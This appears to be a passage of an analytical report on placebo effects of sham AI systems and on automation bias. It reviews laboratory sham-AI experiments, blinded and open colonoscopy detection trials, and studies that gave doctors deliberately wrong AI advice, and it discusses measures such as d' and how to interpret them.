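Both groups thought they did better with the sham system, even the group given a negative description of it. Averaged over forecasts and estimates made afterwards, participants put their score at 142 letters out of 200 with the system and 130 without it. They actually got about 180 right either way. Kloft and colleagues had predicted that the negative description would lower expectations and might harm performance, as a "nocebo" does in medicine. They conclude that people come to the laboratory with such a favourable view of AI that a few sentences cannot undo it, and they call this AI performance bias.

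They then gave only the negative description to 95 people online and asked what they expected, without having them do the task. Many written explanations support the idea of a prior belief in AI. One person wrote that the AI "will be programmed to do the task, and I am not". In about half the explanations, people said they trusted AI systems in general or assumed that an assistant must help.

But some participants had probably not taken in what they read. The researchers required about half of the online group to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing. Participants without this check expected to get about 20 more letters correct with the AI system than without it. Those who passed it expected about three more, a difference not distinguishable from zero. They were still mildly optimistic about their speed and overall performance, so the check reduced the bias but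 did not remove it.

The negative description also gave participants a reason to expect some benefit. Before reading about the first users' bad experiences, they read the same opening as the other group, which explained that people perform more efficiently when a task's difficulty fits their stress level and that the research team had built a system to achieve this. Kloft and colleagues argue that participants can't have been trying to please the researchers, because those given the negative description improved when it predicted they would get worse. The opening weakens that argument, because participants who knew that the team had built the system might well have guessed that the team wanted it to work.

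The laboratory experiment was not a strong test of the difference between the descriptions. Kloft and colleagues had planned for 92 participants, and tested most of the negative group before the positive group instead of mixing the two. People with the negative description rated their overall performance with the system about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the plausible range extends to almost a full point. They were also less likely to agree that the system had made the task easier. The description may well have had an effect too small for this experiment to establish.

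### A computer mouse, a brain interface and a news feed

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) also found that expectations rose. They had 28 students click on targets of different sizes and distances with an ordinary office mouse. In one condition, the students believed that predictive AI was smoothing their movements. In another, they rested their left hand on a sensor and believed that AI was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the set-up more convincing, and no participant suspected a deception.

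| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in expectations was reliable. In interviews, people called the "predictive" mouse smoother, faster and more intuitive, but some had noticed it overshooting. People who expected more from the mouse did not perform better with it, so the experiment did not replicate the correlation that Kosch and colleagues found. The results don't contradict Kloft and colleagues, who found responses about 1% faster, because 28 people are too few to detect a change that small. The combined score was about 1% higher with the "biosensor" than with the ordinary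 mouse.

In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) told people that an AI system was reading their brain waves through an electrode cap and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their perception. Participants then turned over cards for points and could stop at any time before hitting a losing card. The 27 people in the analysis expected 480 points with the system and 347 without it. They did not take detectably more risks overall when they thought the system was on, but those who expected the largest gains did. Because the game was rigged, the study could not test whether anyone became better at it.

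Villa and colleagues conclude that participants still believed the system improved their performance after they had used it. Their agreement that they did better with the system averaged 4.81 out of 7 beforehand and 4.44 afterwards. But the researchers compared these ratings with 3, which they treated as neutral, although the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4. With 27 participants, 4.81 is clearly above the midpoint, but 4.44 is not. Many participants may have been undecided by the end.

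*The Illusion of Control* (2018) reported a related effect, in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When a team that included three of the original researchers tried to reproduce the effect, they found a much smaller one (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, 2025). These settings were not AI assistants, but the result is a reason for caution about placebo effects that rest on one or two small experiments.

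### Are studies biased in favour of AI?

Kosch and colleagues argue that many published findings may be biased in favour of new technologies, because participants usually know which system is new. Welsch, who worked on both the word puzzles and the letter task, says in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems". Kosch says in Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* that evaluating new technologies accurately requires placebo-controlled studies.

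The argument is strong for studies that ask people how much they expect an AI system to help or how well they think they did with it, because a system with no function can raise both ratings. The argument is weaker for other ratings. None of the four teams that tested a sham AI system found a reliable effect on workload, and the elaborate "biosensor" mouse had, if anything, the worst usability score. When Kloft and colleagues asked participants directly whether the AI system had improved their performance, the average answer was close to neutral.

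The evidence on accuracy does not support the university's headline. People in the second word-puzzle experiment expected the sham to add about eight percentage points, but it added 0.4. In the letter task, accuracy rose by 0.7 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations. An effect of that size in every experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review would account for about an eighth of the 0.64 standard deviations that people gained from working with a real AI system. The uncertainty is large, though, because the range for the word puzzles extends to six points, which is about 0.3 standard deviations, or nearly half of that gain. Nobody knows whether effects on anagrams and letter recognition carry over to diagnosing a scan or judging a legal argument.

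Kosch and colleagues distinguish placebo studies, which compare a sham system with no system, from placebo-controlled studies, which compare a sham system with a real one. All the AI experiments above are placebo studies. They show that an announcement can change expectations, but they did not measure how much of a working AI system's advantage disappears when the comparison group believes it has one too. To measure that, researchers need to vary what they tell participants separately from whether they give them a working system.

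### No advice to accept or reject

Researchers can use an assistant that does nothing to isolate the effect of believing in it. Suppose people working alone answer 60 of 100 two-option questions correctly, people with a sham assistant that offers no answers get 62, and people with a real AI advisor get 75. If the effects add up, belief accounts for two of the 15 points gained and access to the advice for the other 13. But if the real advisor is also right 75 times, people could have gained those 13 points by copying it. Subtracting the placebo effect gives a more accurate estimate of the AI's benefit, but it doesn't show whether anyone caught the AI's mistakes.

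The sham condition can't show this either, because it offers no right advice to accept or wrong advice to reject. Without acceptance rates, researchers can't calculate d' or c. An overseer who accepts all advice and one who checks all of it would both have to rely on their own knowledge, and they would get the same score if they knew the same amount.

A strong belief in AI also doesn't necessarily make people defer to it more. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller (2023) in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment, however, the AI label made people more likely to change their answers.

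The effect on effort might reverse once an assistant gives answers. In the letter task, participants had to identify every letter themselves, so trusting the AI system could not save them any work. But someone who trusts an AI system that supplies a diagnosis can stop looking at the scan. To test whether people do this, researchers need a sham that gives participants something to judge, such as the sham detection system in a colonoscopy trial.

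## A sham detection system in a colonoscopy trial

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera into the large bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

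*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared a real detection system with a sham at a hospital in Sichuan, China. The laboratory shams in the previous section gave participants no advice. In this trial, doctors examined patients without knowing whether their AI was real.

### Why it matters whether the doctor knows

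In a trial of detection software, the doctor's expectations matter most. If the control group has an ordinary colonoscopy, the doctor always knows whether the AI is on, and may search harder when it is, or search less carefully and rely on the software.

In *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn that doctors in such open trials may feel pressure to outdo the AI or to rely on it too much. They also mention the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know they are being studied. These biases can raise or lower the measured benefit, so readers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

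Pathologists provide some protection because they check the removed tissue under a microscope, so an endoscopist's enthusiasm cannot cause harmless tissue to be counted as an adenoma. But they never see adenomas that the endoscopist missed by searching carelessly.

### The observer and the second monitor

Wang and colleagues enrolled 1,046 patients aged 18 to 75 between September 2018 and January 2019. After excluding 36, they randomly assigned 508 to the AI and 502 to the sham. In both groups, the system's output appeared on a second monitor visible only to an observer, who told the endoscopist about alerts. According to Shi and colleagues, the observer mentioned an alert only if the endoscopist had not already found the spot.

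This arrangement removed the clearest clue that the system was a sham, because an endoscopist who could see the boxes would soon notice if it failed to mark obvious polyps. When the observer said nothing, the endoscopist could not tell whether the system had marked only polyps the endoscopist had also found, had marked nothing or was not working at all.

The observer's reports could still reveal to endoscopists which system was in use. They might suspect a sham if it never raised an alert, or if it marked only folds and bubbles. A convincing sham needs about as many false alarms as the real system, but even then only the real system will keep pointing out polyps the endoscopist has missed, and this difference is harder to hide when the AI is better. The observer, who saw the screen, may also have been able to tell the systems apart.

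Researchers can check whether the concealment worked by asking doctors to guess. Bang's blinding index is the share who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly, with "don't know" counted as zero. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the guesses were no better than chance. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists had to say whether material came from an AI or a junior colleague. They were right in 27% of cases, wrong in 25% and unsure in the rest, and the index was close to zero for both sources. In the Sichuan trial, the most informative guesses would come from endoscopists who had just learned that they had missed a real polyp.

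### More small adenomas

Wang and colleagues excluded another 24 patients from each group. Endoscopists found adenomas in 165 of the remaining 484 patients with the AI (34.1%) and in 132 of 478 with the sham (27.6%). The odds ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79), and the gain was 6.5 percentage points (roughly 0.7 to 12.3). The best estimate is therefore that endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in one more patient for every 15 they examined, but the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice as large.

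The polyps that endoscopists missed and the AI caught were generally small and flat, with unclear edges and the same colour as their surroundings. Some were partly behind a fold or at the edge of the picture. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this trial and five other early ones. In all six, endoscopists found more adenomas under 5 mm in the AI group, and in some they also found more under 10 mm.

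Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The absolute number of small and diminutive adenomas with high-grade dysplasia*, pooled 2,730 polyps from this trial and three others at the same hospital. High-grade dysplasia, an advanced precancerous change, was present in 2.2% of polyps under 10 mm and 22% of larger ones. But the smaller polyps were so much more common that they accounted for 57 of the 83 cases.

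### Two open trials at the same hospital

Two of those other trials are the best comparison with the blinded one. They used the same software and experienced endoscopists, but the endoscopists knew when the AI was on. The table uses figures from Hsieh and colleagues. Its last column shows how much longer endoscopists took to withdraw the camera with the AI, excluding time spent on biopsies.

| Trial | Control group | Detection rate, control | Detection rate, AI | Gain (points) | Extra time with AI |
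|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First open trial | No AI | 20.3% | 29.1% | 8.8 | 7 seconds |
| Open trial with a single monitor | No AI | 20.9% | 29.0% | 8.1 | 5 seconds |
| Blinded trial | Sham | 27.6% | 34.1% | 6.5 | 7 seconds |

The open trials combined show a gain of about 8.5 points, two points more than the blinded trial. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, so knowing about the AI may have added nothing to the gain or may account for all of it. The times do not suggest that endoscopists searched longer because they knew the AI was on, although they may have searched more attentively.

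Detection rates in the control groups differ more between the open and blinded trials than the gains from the AI do. Endoscopists with the sham found adenomas in 27.6% of patients, almost as many as endoscopists with the real AI found in the open trials. The sham may have had a placebo effect, or the observer's presence may have made the endoscopists more careful. The patients may also have had more adenomas, since the detection rate with the real AI was about five points higher in the blinded trial too. Separating these explanations would have required a third group with no system and no observer.

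The observer also changed the system being tested by filtering its alerts. Researchers who counted every alert in recorded examinations found 26 or 27 false ones per patient, 91% of which lasted less than half a second. An endoscopist watching the AI's boxes sees these brief alerts, but in the blinded trial they went through the observer first. A difference between the blinded and open trials could therefore come from the observer's filtering as well as from the endoscopists' beliefs.

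### Mixed results since 2024

Later researchers rarely tried to blind endoscopists. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* calls blinding unfeasible because the software is interactive, although Wang and colleagues had already done it. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review, rates all the detection trials it includes as unblinded.

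On average, the trials favour AI. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials in which the detection rate rose from 36.7% to 44.7% with AI. *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, by Seager, Sharp and colleagues, reports a trial of 2,032 patients at 12 English hospitals that found 1.56 adenomas per examination with AI and 1.21 without.

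Other trials found no significant gain in the adenoma detection rate. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* covers a trial in five German private practices, and AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* covers a trial at nine centres for people with a hereditary cancer risk. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes a 2025 trial of people having colonoscopies for screening or as follow-up to a stool test. The intervals in the table are approximate and were calculated from the published rates.

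| Trial | Patients | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German practices | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (−5 to 8) |
| Hereditary risk centres | 733 | 31% | 34% | 3 (−4 to 10) |
| Europe and Canada | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0.7 (−8 to 9) |
| Screening and follow-up | 1,373 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 0.8 (−4 to 6) |

The first three intervals include the 6.5-point gain from the blinded Sichuan trial, so these trials contradict it less than their headlines suggest. According to heise online, the German trial would have needed over 6,000 patients per group to confirm an effect as small as the one it found.

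The lack of blinding doesn't obviously explain the smaller gains in these four open trials. If enthusiasm for AI had inflated their results, their gains should have been larger than the blinded trial's. But open trials could also understate the benefit if doctors without the AI tried harder to prove they didn't need it. In the German trial, the control group's detection rate was 32.9%, well above the 25% the researchers had assumed when planning it. They attribute the missing benefit partly to a ceiling effect, in which good doctors leave less for the AI to find, but extra effort by the control group would produce the same pattern.

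The quality of the unaided examination probably matters. Endoscopists at the hereditary risk centres took about 15 minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with six or seven in Sichuan. Experience alone is a weaker explanation, because the Sichuan endoscopists were experienced too, and experts gained 12.6 points in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a trial without full randomisation.

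The largest field study is also evidence against a simple ceiling effect. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers over 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. This is a relative gain of about 4.9 points, despite a high starting rate, and it did not depend on the endoscopists' specialty or years since qualifying. The endoscopists knew they had the AI, so this study can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of that knowledge either.

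### A measure that rewards accepting every alert

The Sichuan trial shows that researchers can use a sham with professionals doing real work. It also gives better evidence that the alerts themselves help than an open trial would. But the adenoma detection rate does not measure whether endoscopists reject wrong alerts.

An endoscopist's best strategy for a high detection rate is to remove everything the AI marks. The endoscopist would then find every adenoma the AI found, and the pathologist would sort out the harmless tissue later. Rejecting an alert cannot raise the detection rate, and it can lower the rate if the alert was correct.

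That strategy can lead to unnecessary removals. Endoscopists in the Sichuan trial removed 200 non-neoplastic polyps (growths that were not adenomas) with the AI and 113 with the sham. Hsieh and colleagues caution that some of these removals may have been justified, because some such growths can also lead to cancer. The removals are not clear failures of oversight either, since the growths were polyps, which the software is supposed to mark.

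Counts of false alarms don't solve the problem. The early trials reported only 0.07 to 0.2 per examination, and some of these trials defined a false alarm as a continuously marked area that the endoscopist judged not to be a polyp. Under this definition, an alert counts as false only if the endoscopist rejects it, so acceptance when wrong is always zero and d' can't be meaningfully calculated. To calculate d', researchers would need independent experts to judge every alert from the recording, and a record of which alerts the endoscopist followed.

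### A sham that radiologists can reject

Shi and colleagues designed a sham AI for radiologists looking for aneurysms, weak bulges in brain arteries, on CT scans. They trained a model to miss nearly all aneurysms while raising false alarms about as often as the real AI. They plan to include 6,450 patients at 25 Chinese hospitals. A junior radiologist first reads each scan alone and marks any aneurysms. The software then shows only additional suggestions, so a lack of suggestions does little to reveal the sham. A senior radiologist then reviews the report. The researchers will use Bang's index to check the blinding. Since a sham could cause missed diagnoses, they will also halt the trial at any hospital where the share of scans with reported abnormalities falls by more than 5%. CenterWatch's *IDEAL Study* lists the end of December 2026 as the expected completion date.

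In a preliminary experiment, Shi, Hu and colleagues (*Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, 2025) had 28 radiologists read scans from 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The real AI found 96% of the aneurysms and the sham found none. Without assistance, the radiologists made 823 of a possible 1,400 correct detections (28 radiologists times 50 patients with aneurysms). After seeing the sham's output, they dropped 44 of these and added seven they had missed, so their sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 56.1%. Because the sham did slight harm, comparing the real AI with it exaggerates the real AI's benefit. Sensitivity with the real AI was 20.7 points higher than with the sham but only about 18 points higher than without assistance.

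Because this sham makes suggestions, the experiment also allows a rough estimate of how well radiologists told right suggestions from wrong ones. With the real AI, radiologists recovered about 44% of the aneurysms they had missed alone. The sham wrongly marked 24% of the patients without aneurysms, and radiologists' specificity (the share of those patients they correctly cleared) fell by 2.6 percentage points. If accepting false marks caused the whole fall, radiologists accepted about one in nine of them. Those rates give a d' of about 1.1, compared with 0.43 for the disagreements in Berger and colleagues' data. The estimate relies on net changes and combines the real AI's right suggestions with the sham's wrong ones, which may have been easier to dismiss than the real AI's mistakes.

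## Wrong AI advice given to doctors on purpose

The sham for aneurysm scans never found an aneurysm, so radiologists could not gain anything by trusting it. A degraded advisor is closer to a real AI system because it mixes right and wrong advice. In three experiments, researchers gave doctors this kind of mixed advice without telling them about the planted errors. In all three, doctors did worse when the advice was wrong. Many researchers take this as proof of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

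### Three sets of planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score on which 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026) writes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the radiologists believed they were using a newly developed product, and that the first 10 cases were meant to make it credible.

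In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) surveyed 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They assessed the first two patients without AI. For the next six, they also saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. The scores came from a standard, reasonably accurate model for three of these patients and from a biased model for the other three.

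The bias affected one diagnosis and followed a simple rule, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial registration. For some clinicians, the biased model always gave heart failure a high score if the patient had a body mass index of 30 or more. For others, it always found pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, or COPD when the X-ray had a certain filter. The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Clinicians did not know which model they were seeing.

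About half of them also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray most affected a high score. With the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the scores. But the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

The third experiment used a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led in the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half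 of them got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

| Experiment | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | not measured |
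| Mammograms, 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | not measured |
| Mammograms, 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | not measured |
| Respiratory failure, scores only | 75.9% | 61.7% | 73.0% |
| Respiratory failure, scores and heatmaps | 77.4% | 63.9% | 73.0% |
| Language model, six written cases | 84.9% | 73.3% | not measured |

For respiratory failure, "right advice" means advice from the standard model, which also makes mistakes. In the language-model trial, the figure for wrong advice averages three cases with planted errors and three without. The 84.9% and 73.3% scores cover the whole diagnostic reasoning, including the evidence for each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

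Accuracy fell by 37 to 60 points for mammograms and by 12 to 14 points in the other two experiments, but most of that gap comes from how the researchers calculated the averages. Jabbour and colleagues averaged over three diagnoses, only one of which had a planted bias. If that diagnosis accounts for the whole difference between the two models, accuracy on it was about 43 points lower with the biased model. In Qazi's trial, the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 points over six cases, or 28 points if it all came from the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it scored about 40 points lower on the cases with errors.

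### Random errors and errors with a pattern

An overseer must check each piece of advice to catch errors scattered at random. If the errors follow a pattern, the overseer can also learn when to distrust the advisor.

Suppose an advisor is right about 70 of 100 patients, each with two possible diagnoses. If the 30 errors fall at random, an overseer with no medical knowledge can do no better than accept all the advice and score 70. But suppose 28 of the errors fall among the 40 patients aged over 80. An overseer who has learned to reject all advice about these patients, without looking at a single scan, gets 28 of the 40 right and wrongly rejects the other 12 answers. Accepting the advice about everyone else gives another 58 right answers, for a total of 86. This overseer accepts 83% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, which gives a d' of about 2.5, far higher than any real result so far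 in this report.

A learned rule of this kind is useful only as long as the AI system keeps failing in the same way. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's warning that even experienced colleagues might overlook changes in a system's performance after a software update. Researchers who want to measure case-by-case checking should therefore make the errors unpredictable. Qazi's team shuffled the order of the cases for this reason.

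Clinicians could in principle have learned to predict the errors that Jabbour and colleagues planted, but three patients with a biased score gave them very little to learn from. They also had little reason to look for a pattern, since two thirds of them did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased by patient group, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The experiment is good evidence that clinicians don't spot a biased model straight away, but it doesn't show whether they would spot one over a few months on a ward where they learn how their patients' illnesses turned out.

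Real AI errors tend to fall on difficult cases. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI system's own mistakes instead of planting any. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with the AI. The researchers had chosen the set to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm. Without the AI, the readers cleared only 21% of those healthy cases, probably because the features that misled the AI also misled them.

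If researchers plant errors at random, many will fall on easy cases, where a doctor can spot them without effort. Such an experiment may overestimate how well doctors catch real errors. Planted errors are also usually far more common than real ones. Sánchez notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is well above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Doctors who see that many errors may become more suspicious than doctors who see one a month.

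The size of the error also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in which researchers moved 30% of an AI system's BI-RADS suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When six radiologists saw the altered suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they decided first, they gave up a correct answer for the altered suggestion 34% of the time. With heatmaps, both figures fell to about 17%, a much better result than Jabbour and colleagues found. But everyone saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

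### Beginners and experts

In the mammogram experiment, a radiologist who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. The averages in the table work out at 62% for inexperienced radiologists, 64% for moderately experienced ones and 71% for very experienced ones. Only the very experienced group, who had more than 15 years of experience on average according to the Radiological Society of North America, did better than accepting every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

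Experience still made a clear difference. If all the mistakes under wrong advice matched the suggestion, inexperienced radiologists accepted 80% of right suggestions and 80% of wrong ones, which gives a d' of zero. Very experienced radiologists accepted 82% and 55%, for a d' of about 0.8. (The true values may be somewhat higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.)

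But the very experienced radiologists may have done better only because they knew more. Suppose a radiologist knows some answers for certain, follows the AI on most of the others and gets the rest wrong. The inexperienced group's results fit someone who knows 20% of the answers and follows the AI on 75% of the others, while the very experienced group's results fit 46% and 68%. If so, the very experienced group knew more than twice as many answers but was almost as ready to follow the AI when it didn't know. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody read the mammograms without advice.

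*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that included unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. Without the AI, the three experience groups rated nearly the same share of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable (60% to 63%). With the false marks, the share fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The groups' unaided ratings of these scans were too similar to explain that difference. The very experienced readers may still have been more certain of their unaided answers, and each group supplied only 30 readings of these scans.

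Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper divide by experience among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Every report had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each trainee saw one of them. This design gives a better comparison than the mammogram experiment, where each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different images. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step for the patient in 77% of cases with a sound estimate and 45% with a wrong one. For those in their last two years, who had all worked in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%.

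The trainees also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Senior trainees gave sound estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while junior trainees gave sound estimates a median of 4 and wrong ones a median of 3. The juniors therefore had some sense that the wrong estimates were less reliable, but often acted on them anyway.

Senior trainees resisted almost all the wrong advice, while radiologists with 15 years' experience did not, most likely because the trainees' task was easier. The trainees read written findings instead of interpreting images, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. An expert's resistance to wrong advice in one experiment is weak evidence of how the same expert would handle a subtler error. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment had a median of 14 years' experience, but their median sensitivity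 for the cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

### Does a fall in accuracy prove deference?

Anyone who gives advice some weight will do worse when it is wrong than when it is right, unless they catch every error. A fall in accuracy on the same cases therefore shows that the advice influenced the doctors, but not that they deferred to it. A doctor may miss an error in ChatGPT's recommendation because the medical content is convincing, rather than accept the recommendation because of its source. Anchoring could also contribute, as it did with random numbers.

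*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues on the role of the advice's source. They gave doctors advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label, so they didn't need to think it came from an AI to be misled by it. They may have deferred to both sources, though, because the other label, according to Sánchez, was a human expert.

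Comparing a doctor's answers before and after advice is more informative than comparing different cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.74 and a c of almost zero, so the physicians had no general tendency to accept or reject the model's answers when they disagreed with it.

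Researchers who count only errors that the AI probably caused can get much lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* found a rate of about 7% among pathologists for automation bias "in its purest form". Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

Taib and colleagues' results have another possible explanation. With the AI, readers missed more of the cancers that it had missed, but they also cleared more of the healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%). If they had been following the AI's marks, they should have cleared fewer. Greater reluctance to call women back in the second round would explain both changes. Alternatively, readers may have found some of the false alarms reassuring. The AI displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance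 on mammography* shows a healthy case whose marks scored only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this case without the AI, and two did so with it.

Doctors don't follow language models in every setting. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors who copied it would have scored far higher. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial did not test why they gained so little.

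### When it is reasonable to follow wrong advice

Even if a doctor did accept wrong advice because of its source, that may have been the right decision given what the doctor knew. Collins made this point about people who had been told that an AI was 85% accurate. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment didn't need to be told, because they had just seen 10 right suggestions in a row. The AI's accuracy in the test was 70%, but a radiologist who recognised all 10 suggestions as right and began with no opinion about the AI could reasonably estimate it at 11/12, or 92%. This estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

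That difference can reverse the best decision. Suppose a radiologist is 75% sure that a growth is benign, and the AI then calls it malignant. If the two make independent errors and the AI is right 92% of the time for both kinds of growth, the probability that the growth is benign falls to

(0.75 × 0.08) / (0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92) ≈ 0.21

The radiologist should follow the AI. If the AI's accuracy is 70%, the same calculation gives a 0.56 probability of "benign", so the radiologist should keep that diagnosis. A researcher who leads participants to believe in the higher accuracy and then tests them with the 70% AI will record automation bias even in someone who reasons perfectly.

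This defence doesn't apply when a doctor could easily have seen the error, and it is weaker for the doctors in Pakistan, whose course had taught them to evaluate a language model's output critically. Even where the defence holds, the patient is no safer, so a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors still has a problem.

### No advice, and the truth about the advice

Two additional groups would make these results much easier to interpret. The first would do the same cases without advice. Jabbour and colleagues had unaided cases, so they could show that the biased model lowered accuracy more than the standard model raised it. In the mammogram experiment, how to interpret the inexperienced radiologists' scores of 79.7% and 19.8% depends on what they would have scored alone. The table shows three possibilities, assuming they would have done equally well on both sets of mammograms.

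| Accuracy alone | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Overall effect with 30% wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | 10 points | +32 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 30 points | +12 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 55 points | −13 points |

The published figures are consistent with all three rows of the table. In the first two, radiologists did better with the AI than without it, even though the researchers had deliberately made it give wrong advice. In the third, they disregarded most of what they knew. Qazi's trial also lacks a group without AI advice. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, gave both groups access to ChatGPT's recommendations.

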